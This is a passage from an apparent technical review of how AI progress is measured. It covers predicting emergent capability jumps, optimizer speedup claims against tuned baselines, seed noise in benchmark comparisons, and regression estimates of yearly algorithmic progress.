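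*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for a mechanism for sudden jumps in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs, and the timing differed between runs. This would explain how a single skill can appear suddenly while loss, which averages over many kinds of text, falls smoothly.

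### Predicting a jump from smaller models

If practice on a task moves the jump to weaker models, a developer might use those models to predict when stronger ones will succeed without practice. Snell and colleagues tried this with saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model from different points in its training. They trained these further on different amounts of task data and recorded the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise. The relation fitted the curve

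E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where D is the number of task examples, E is the loss at which the jump begins, and k, a and C are constants. To predict the jump for an ordinary prompt, they set D to the handful of examples that the prompt contains. They then compared the prediction with the results of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which had not influenced the fit.

On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. The method could predict ahead by up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on CoLA, a grammar test, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI had predicted scores ahead by 1,000 times the compute, for tasks on which models had already risen above chance. Predicting the first rise is harder because the untrained scores contain almost no information about it.

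Snell and colleagues also forecast results on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. They expected scores to start rising at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without a larger Llama 2 trained on the same data. The forecast put the jump at a loss only 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 in the loss, which counted as a success in the earlier tests, could mean a large difference in model size.

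Even ordinary trends are less dependable than that 1,000-fold prediction suggests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple curve in pretraining loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed sudden jumps. On others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to fit a curve or showed no trend.

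The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a conclusion about training data. When the researchers measured loss on the C4 dataset, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The ranking reversed when they measured loss on computer code. Trends also did not always carry over between studies. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices, among other changes. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, so the 39% is not a reliable estimate for benchmarks in general.

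Newer methods use more information than compute or average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a learned model that takes in more detail about each training run, but still calls reliable prediction of test scores a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute. It also cites studies of finished models in which post-training produced large differences between models with similar compute. A forecast based on pretraining alone can therefore miss much of what post-training adds.

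## New architectures and optimizers against better-tuned baselines

Developers who credit an improvement to a new architecture or training method usually show that the new method beats the standard one. If they tuned the new method carefully but took the old one's settings from a published recipe, the comparison measures the difference in tuning as well as the difference in method. The clearest evidence of this problem comes from optimizers. Researchers have repeatedly claimed that new optimizers train language models about twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer, and others have since repeated the comparisons with equal tuning.

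### Claimed speedups over AdamW

After each batch of training text, the computer works out the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. AdamW then updates every parameter w separately:

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here m is a running average of the parameter's gradient and v is a running average of the squared gradient. Dividing by √v makes step sizes similar for parameters with large and small gradients. η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls each parameter slightly towards zero. The developer has to choose settings like η, ε and λ, which are called hyperparameters.

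Muon, the best known of the newer optimizers, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. It averages the gradients, then adjusts the resulting matrix so that the update is about equally strong in every direction rather than dominated by a few. If the averaged matrix has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces it with approximately UVᵀ.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) listed the speedups that developers had claimed over AdamW: 1.4 times for Soap, 2 times for Muon, Sophia, Mars and several others, and 3 times for Dion. Several of these developers had taken their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a 100-million-parameter model about twice as fast, so a new optimizer with no real advantage could have seemed twice as fast as AdamW.

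Giving both optimizers the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either. AdamW worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while a similar optimizer called Lion needed about 0.6.

### Retuning every optimizer

Wen and colleagues compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of training text, from Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter to eight times that.

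For six combinations of model size and data, they tuned every hyperparameter of every optimizer. They varied one setting at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. In one case, a longer warm-up and a smaller batch lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. That is only 1.1%, but Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. By the same rule, the two changes would be worth about 20% more compute.

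Some settings had nearly the same best value everywhere, so the researchers retuned only the others for six further combinations. AdamW had four settings to retune (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate. Full tuning would have taken too much compute for most of the 1.2-billion-parameter runs, so the researchers fitted a formula to the best values from the 12 smaller cases and used its predictions.

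To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and read off how much text AdamW would need to match the new optimizer:

speedup = tokens AdamW needs / tokens the new optimizer used

This is a compute-equivalent gain, provided that the new optimizer adds little computation of its own.

No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Optimizers that work on whole matrices, such as Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 times as fast on models up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, Muon trained on 193 billion tokens matched the loss AdamW would have reached with about 212 billion. With a twofold speedup, it would have matched AdamW at 386 billion. Muon's lower loss didn't lead to better test results. The models averaged 67.0% on ten benchmarks with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. A scaling law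 fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Soap's results support the view that poor tuning had inflated the claimed speedups. Its developers had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. But tuning the baseline did not always make the comparison fair. Sophia's developers also chose a good learning rate for AdamW, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With shuffled text, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below 500 million parameters.

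Comparisons made partway through training can also mislead, because loss curves can cross when the learning rate decays near the end. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes Muon as typically fast only early in training. Its updates keep the same overall size, so they tend to overshoot when the model is close to a solution.

### Earlier cases

New architectures have also benefited from comparison with weak baselines. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, were long the standard for image recognition. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches and relate them through attention. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the usual account that large vision transformers trained on large datasets beat ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, by a significant margin.

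However, ResNets date from 2015, and training methods had improved since then. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained an unchanged ResNet-50 with newer methods and reached 80.4% on ImageNet without extra data, about four points above the accuracy CLIP had matched. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) also updated the architecture, producing a purely convolutional network that competed well with leading vision transformers, although researchers had already studied many of its design choices separately.

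Transformers might still have been better at very large scale. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained convolutional networks on JFT-4B, a huge set of labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After further training on ImageNet, these networks matched vision transformers trained with similar compute, and the best one reached 90.4% accuracy. Much of the transformers' apparent advantage had therefore come from data and compute. However, the comparison relied on published transformer results and covered only image classification. In language, transformers have kept a clear lead over the older LSTM networks.

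For language models, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase at Google. They kept the hyperparameters fixed and held either the parameter count or the computation roughly constant. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly small, such as a different activation function, or made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in the same codebase. Errors in the rebuilt code are unlikely to explain the results, because the researchers asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check it, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

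But fixed hyperparameters can favour the baseline, because its users have had years to find settings that suit it. Two of the variants did so badly with the standard optimizer that Narang and colleagues switched them to another. They deliberately kept the other settings fixed to find out which changes help without retuning. The results are useful to a developer who wants a quick improvement, but they can't show how good a modification could become with retuning.

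In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the algorithm PPO earned more reward than its predecessor, TRPO. Both algorithms limit how far one update can change the system's behavior, and PPO's central idea is a simpler way to do this. PPO's code also contained small additions that its published description left out or treated as minor. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found that these additions, rather than the central idea, produced most of PPO's gain over TRPO.

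### How large a difference must be

Even perfectly tuned methods get different scores by chance, because each run has its own random seed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by training ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in initial parameters and ten that differed only in data order.

Few developers can repeat a large run ten times, so the researchers looked for a measure that needs only one run. They took saved versions of one model from the end of its training and calculated the standard deviation of their scores on each benchmark. Benchmarks with a higher standard deviation also tended to vary more between seeds, with an R² of 0.82 when the seeds changed the initial parameters and 0.86 when they changed the data order.

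Suppose that a researcher trains one model with each method and both scores have a standard deviation of s. The difference between two scores varies more than either score alone, by a factor of √2. If the variation follows a bell curve, chance produces a difference larger than

1.96 × √2 × s ≈ 2.77 × s

in only 5% of comparisons between equally good methods. On the science test ARC Challenge, s was 2.1% of the score for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the old method scores 50%, then s is 1.05 points, and the new method has to be about 2.9 points better before the difference counts. A score of 52% would be weak evidence that it is better at all.

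Repeating the runs helps, but slowly, because the smallest detectable difference shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The researcher would need about nine runs of each method to detect a one-point improvement here.

The requirement varies greatly between benchmarks. In this table, the variation comes from Heineman and colleagues, the required difference from the formula above, and all figures are percentages of the model's score:

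| Benchmark | Variation, 1.5 billion parameters | Required difference | Variation, 32 billion parameters | Required difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.1 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4 | 34 | 3.7 | 10 |
| GSM8K | 15.3 | 42 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

These thresholds are approximate. If a model was still improving at the end of training, the variation includes real progress, which makes the threshold too high. The threshold may be too low if seeds cause lasting differences that don't show up in a single run.

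Testing also adds noise when a model chooses its words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores varied most on mathematics tests with 30 or 40 questions, where a single answer is worth about three points. Published error bars usually cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as that uncertainty.

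*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Google study with 19 other modifications and allowed for seed noise. Three runs of the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline averaged 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53% across 12 benchmarks, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. With 19 tests, however, about one would look significant by chance, and only two of the six passed a stricter test that allows for this. One of those two, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

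The other, Softpick, is less certain than it looks, because the stricter test treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. When the researchers compared three runs of Softpick with three of the baseline, the p-value was 0.0053. Multiplying that by 19, the number of tests, gives 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also didn't tune each modification separately, so some that failed might have succeeded with their own settings.

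### Does Muon's advantage shrink with size?

The decline that Wen and colleagues found may also be partly due to poor tuning, this time of Muon. They checked their predicted settings with a full round of tuning at 1.2 billion parameters, but for AdamW, not Muon. Qiu and colleagues argue that Muon's learning rate and weight decay must both change with model size in a particular way, and that rules that work well for AdamW can work badly for Muon. With their rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled both settings in a way that works for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

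*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the original comparison, reached a similar conclusion. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. In a run with 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

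Hyperball also improves Adam, so AdamW is no longer the right baseline for judging Muon's part in the gain. On a public speed benchmark, AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach the target loss, Adam with Hyperball took 4,875, and Muon took 3,325 with or without Hyperball. Muon's lead on this test is still large, but smaller against the improved Adam. The AdamW figure comes from a single run, while the benchmark lists ordinary Muon as tuned.

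A new method can also be worth adopting because it needs less tuning. As models grew, the best learning rate changed by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball but by up to 4 without it. This matters most for the largest models, where trying many settings is too expensive. On small models, Muon may be harder to tune than AdamW. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 configurations of each optimizer on small language and image models. A configuration picked at random did 13.7% worse than the best, on average, with Muon and 7.5% worse with AdamW. With ten tries, both gaps were below 1%.

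### Muon in large training runs

Developers have now used Muon on much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, and that DeepSeek used Muon for V4. These runs show that Muon works at that scale, but measuring how much it helped would require matching AdamW runs.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA made such comparisons at a smaller scale in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. They trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. They were especially interested in large batches, which let developers spread the work over more chips and finish in fewer steps. Training on 3 trillion tokens takes about 120,000 steps with batches of 25 million tokens, but about 40,000 with batches of 75 million. Muon and a modified version of Soap remained stable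 with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW became unstable or learned less from each token.

This may be a better reason to use Muon than its speedup at ordinary batch sizes. It also helps explain why studies disagree. Wen and colleagues suggest that another group ranked Muon below Mars largely because they used batches of 0.1 million tokens or fewer. Muon's advantage thus depends on batch size, so the effects of optimizer and batch size interact.

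The benchmark results are less clear. These are the scores of NVIDIA's 72-billion-parameter models after 1 trillion tokens:

| Benchmark | AdamW, batches of 25 million tokens | Muon, batches of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.6 | 74.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.5 | 59.6 |
| Programming | 59.0 | 63.5 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 80.8 |
| Everyday reasoning | 82.7 | 83.3 |

Each column comes from one model, and the 0.3-point difference on MMLU is well within the noise that Heineman and colleagues measured. Only the Muon run started with small batches and gradually enlarged them, a schedule that Khona and colleagues found improved Muon's results. They also used a rule to derive Muon's learning rate from AdamW's instead of tuning each optimizer separately. The stability result is therefore more convincing than any of the gains in the table.

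Muon's extra computation can cancel its advantage per step. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. After the same number of steps, Muon had a lower loss at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. In Akhtar and colleagues' tests, Muon took up more than half of the training time, and AdamW did better on language when both had equal time. Those tests used very small models and a basic version of Muon, however. Wen and colleagues cite work in which better programming reduced the overhead of such optimizers to less than 10%.

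A lower pretraining loss may not lead to a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared models after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts them to a task. Models pretrained with Muon did better when there was little pretraining data, but beyond a certain amount, those pretrained with AdamW did better. For larger models, this switch happened at fewer tokens per parameter.

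## Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models

Tuned comparisons of optimizers measure one improvement at a time and take many training runs. To estimate the combined effect of all improvements, researchers more often collect published models and use regression to divide the rise in performance between training compute and everything else. They usually call the part not explained by compute algorithmic progress, although it includes better data as well as better methods. An estimate of 3 times a year means that developers need a third of the previous year's compute to reach the same performance. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that published estimates range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year.

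### Separating compute from time

The simplest equation is

capability = a + k × log(compute) + b × year

Here a is a constant, k is the effect of compute and b is the gain in capability per year at constant compute. If b is 0.3, a developer who waits a year can give up 0.3 units of capability from compute and still match the older model. The logarithm of compute can therefore fall by b/k, which means that the compute needed falls by a factor of

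e^(b/k)

With k at 0.2, that is e^1.5, or about 4.5 times a year.

The regression can tell k and b apart only if compute and date vary separately. Suppose that compute grows at a steady rate g, so that log(compute) = c + g × year. Substituting this into the equation gives

capability = (a + kc) + (kg + b) × year

The data now determine only the sum kg + b, so many pairs of k and b fit equally well. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

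Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute grows tenfold each year and that the best model scores 20 in 2021, 30 in 2022 and 40 in 2023. All of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points per year at constant compute | Yearly efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 10,000 |

A model that departs from the trend can show which explanation is right. If someone in 2023 trains a model with only the compute of 2021 and it scores 30, two years of progress have added 10 points, so the third explanation is right. But if the model scores 28, the yearly factor is 4.6, and if it scores 32, the factor is 32. Chance differences between training runs can easily shift a score by two points.

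Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Data from the leading models alone therefore provide little evidence of how much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms, so researchers have to rely on smaller models or on further assumptions.

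### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from the regression that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. They measured capability by loss on three long-established collections of text, so that they could compare models from 2012 with models from 2023. They took the Chinchilla loss equation and let both of its terms shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−p × year) + (B/D^β) × e^(−q × year)

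The rates p and q measure how quickly newer methods reduce the loss due to limited model size and data. Most versions of the equation omit the irreducible loss, which could not be estimated reliably from the data.

The researchers tried about 90 specifications and judged them by how well they predicted results for models left out of the fit. Their preferred specification implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 6.1 months, a 3.9-fold reduction per year. Combining the main specifications gave a halving time of 7.5 months, or a 3-fold reduction per year, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months (133-fold to 1.4-fold per year). The first version of the paper gave an interval of only 5 to 14 months, based on a single preferred specification. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of specification, which that narrower interval left out.

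The estimated rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023, while compute grew about a millionfold. No pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, because nobody trained the old designs at modern scale. Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues also attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets. By their estimate, algorithms accounted for 24% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, but only 5% between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-2.

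They also added a term for the Transformer itself, and estimated that the architecture lowered the reducible loss by 5.4%, equivalent to 9.6 times the compute (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs instead of comparing published ones, and found a much larger figure for modern training budgets.

### How Epoch AI puts benchmarks on one scale

Loss on old text is a poor measure of whether a model can program or solve mathematics problems. Benchmarks measure these abilities more directly, but leading models often reach nearly full marks within a year or two, so no single benchmark covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

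The method predicts each score from three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If s is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one two units above scores 88%.

A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predictions come as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on the benchmarks used for both, because those scores link the difficulties. For this reason, the researchers kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this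 scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published ECI uses larger numbers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

The fit uses neither compute nor release date, so a later regression on both is not circular. However, a single number does not show specialization. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a software test and worse than predicted on one that required understanding images.

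### One index, several answers

To separate compute from time, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size. Since the recipe is the same, differences in capability within a family should reflect compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each:

| Family | Effect of compute (k) | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
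|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The average k was 0.168. With that value, the leading models improved by 0.297 units a year at constant compute, so the main estimate of algorithmic progress is e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. This is a sensible way to avoid the identification problem, but the result depends on 12 models. The researchers could not explain why k was so low for Llama 3.1, the family that produces the highest estimate.

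They also estimated k from all the models at once, ignoring the date. This gave a k of 0.22 and a yearly gain of 2.7 times when they followed the most capable models, or 3.5 times when they followed the most efficient ones. These figures are probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and a regression without the date attributes some of the benefit of the methods to compute.

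The simple regression on compute and date gave an estimate of 20 times a year for algorithmic progress, with a 95% interval of 7 to 40. The interval for the 3.5 estimate was 2.6 to 4.8, so the two intervals don't overlap, although both estimates use the same capability scores. Each interval accounts for chance variation under one method, but not for the possibility that the method is wrong. Ho and colleagues warn that the simple regression has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms, and they use it only as a check.

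All these estimates also assume a steady yearly gain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and reasoning models appeared at about that time. A single value of b therefore averages the two periods and may not fit either one.

### Catching up with earlier models

Another method needs no value for k. The researcher picks a level of capability, finds the first model to reach it, and tracks the least compute any later model has needed to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this method to models released between 2023 and 2025. It used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. Across the capability levels, the compute needed fell each year by a factor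 of 57 on a weighted average, and the median factor was 16.

This measures how quickly others can repeat an existing result with less compute. That rate can be faster than progress among the leading models because followers can train on a stronger model's output. For example, Alibaba released two Qwen models 7.5 months apart. The second scored higher with about an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to about a 46-fold reduction per year. But it also generated about seven times as much text to answer the same questions, so the extra compute needed to run it offset part of the saving in training.

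When the analyst removed Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. A critic had claimed that these two models drove the result, because both are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute inefficiently. If such a model is the first to reach a level, the next ordinary model looks like a huge advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, reached the same level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less estimated compute. The critic withdrew the claim after the analyst's test.

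The critic's broader complaint is harder to answer, because the estimates for separate levels ran from 2 to 30,000 times a year and each line rested on at most eight models. The method also tends to select errors, since the model with the lowest recorded compute sets the line, and its compute may be lowest because someone underestimated it. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method on their own index and found a median estimate of 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 400, but they considered this method less reliable than their main one. As a warning, they point out that GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Naively extrapolating from that pair would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year.

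| Estimate | Models | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 231, from 2012 to 2023 | Loss equation with time terms | 3 | 1.4 to 133 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main | 179 on the capability scale, fewer with known compute | k from three Llama families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, simple | Models with compute estimates | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
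| MIRI | Models from 2023 to 2025 | Least compute at each level | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2 to 30,000 across levels |

The first row covers only pretraining and the last is about catching up, so the estimates should differ somewhat even if all are right. Anson Ho's own guess in the Epoch AI review is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. All the methods support some gain, and most support a gain of several times a year, but the evidence doesn't justify choosing an estimate of 3 over one of 10.

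### Data mix and architecture

Whatever its size, the date effect combines many things. The regression by Liu and colleagues on 92 open models looks for some of them, using recorded features such as the share of code in the training text in place of the date. These are its average errors in percentage points, without and with those features, next to the errors from simply guessing the median score:

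| Benchmark | Median score | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5 examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a missing word) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Model size and training tokens reduce the error in predicting MMLU scores by about two thirds, and adding the other features reduces it only slightly more. For HumanEval, size and tokens reduce the error by less than a third, which makes sense if programming ability depends heavily on how much code the training data contains.

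Many developers don't disclose their data mix, so Liu and colleagues also estimated it. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorted these into types such as web pages, books and code. Where the true mix was known, the share of web-like text in a model's output correlated closely with the share of web pages in its training data (r = 0.92).

Architecture mattered less than data. After a correction for the tendency to report favourable results, the three most helpful features, including a newer way of encoding word order, each added only about 1.5 to 3.4 points of accuracy. Even these small effects may not be due to architecture, because the correction adjusted for parameters and tokens but not for release date. Models with a design that became popular in 2023 also tend to have that year's better data.

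### Differences between developers

An equation with one effect per year assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI's review, Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption can bias an estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's estimates.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give each major developer its own effect. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. After correcting a score y for guessing, they fitted

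ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + k × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which can keep rising as a score approaches 100%. The remainder is specific to each model. A Shapley value analysis attributed 32% of the variation in performance to compute, 14% to the developer and 47% to the individual model, leaving about 7% for progress shared by all developers.

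Time's small share doesn't mean that shared progress was slow, because the models span only two and a half years, while the 95th percentile of compute is 1,321 times the 5th. With the same yearly progress, time would account for a much larger share in a sample of similar-sized models covering ten years.

The size of the effect is more informative than its share. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.789, and the last period was 0.692 above the first, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The gain over the first period was already 0.702 in the second, which ended in June 2024, and it did not increase in the third. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated at about this time, but Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which may explain much of the disagreement.

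Compute efficiency varied more between developers than between periods. Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much from their compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Even within the same developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th. Given such differences, a forecaster may care more about the best result at each level of compute than about the average result. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates these best results from about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026.

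Among the strongest models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the score rose by 2.5 in log-odds:

| Factor | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |

Methods mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell about 50-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to this drop.

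### Selection, undisclosed compute and practice

Developers tend to publish a model when it does well, so the regressions mostly compare successful designs with each other. In 2024 Ho and colleagues used at most three models per paper in their main analysis, which keeps one research group from dominating the sample but doesn't correct for unpublished failures. The 2025 index favours widely cited models. Liu and colleagues had few models above 50 billion parameters. The sample of 809 models is less varied than its size suggests, since 770 of them are versions of only 211 base models. Many differ only in later fine-tuning, which helps to explain why the individual model accounts for so much.

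Undisclosed compute is a more serious problem for recent models. Mertens and colleagues used one website's estimates of size and training data for 16 models, including the large proprietary ones. GPT-4.5's entry implies about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If that figure is 44 times too high, the error alone would produce the −1.3 in the table, and compute would deserve much less of the credit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had positive developer effects, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The regression therefore can't show whether the companies most often credited with secret techniques have them.

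The researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models and again found that compute mattered most. This check is weaker than it appears, because the published contributions for the leading models in that version add up to 1.2, while the scores rose by 1.8 in log-odds.

Random errors in the compute data also make the link between compute and capability look weaker, which lowers k. The regression then attributes some of the effect of compute to the date, so its estimate of the yearly gain is too high. This may have raised the simple regression's estimate of 20 times a year.

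Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that official compute totals can also leave out distillation and synthetic data, which can take a great deal of compute. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from synthetic text, so some of the company's 60-fold advantage may come from the compute another model used to generate that text. The 2025 index paper excluded models known to be distilled. Including them lowered its estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold a year, but the paper also says that public information often doesn't reveal whether a model was distilled. The 92-model study includes only models with published parameter and token counts, which avoids guesses but leaves out every closed model.

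Practice on benchmarks can also look like algorithmic progress. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same practice, almost all of the newer models' lead disappeared. None of the regressions in this section uses models that had equal practice. The 2024 estimate is the least exposed to this problem because it measures loss on ordinary text. On a mathematics benchmark, Mertens and colleagues found a shared gain of 11 times instead of 7.5, and a 186-fold gap within developers instead of 41-fold. They suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics.

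Ho and colleagues tested for targeting by fitting capabilities separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks that they don't. Fitted capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against targeting having a large effect on the index. However, practice with multiple-choice questions or programming tasks would raise scores on both groups, so its effect would not show up in a comparison between them.

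## Experiments that separate data, model design and scale

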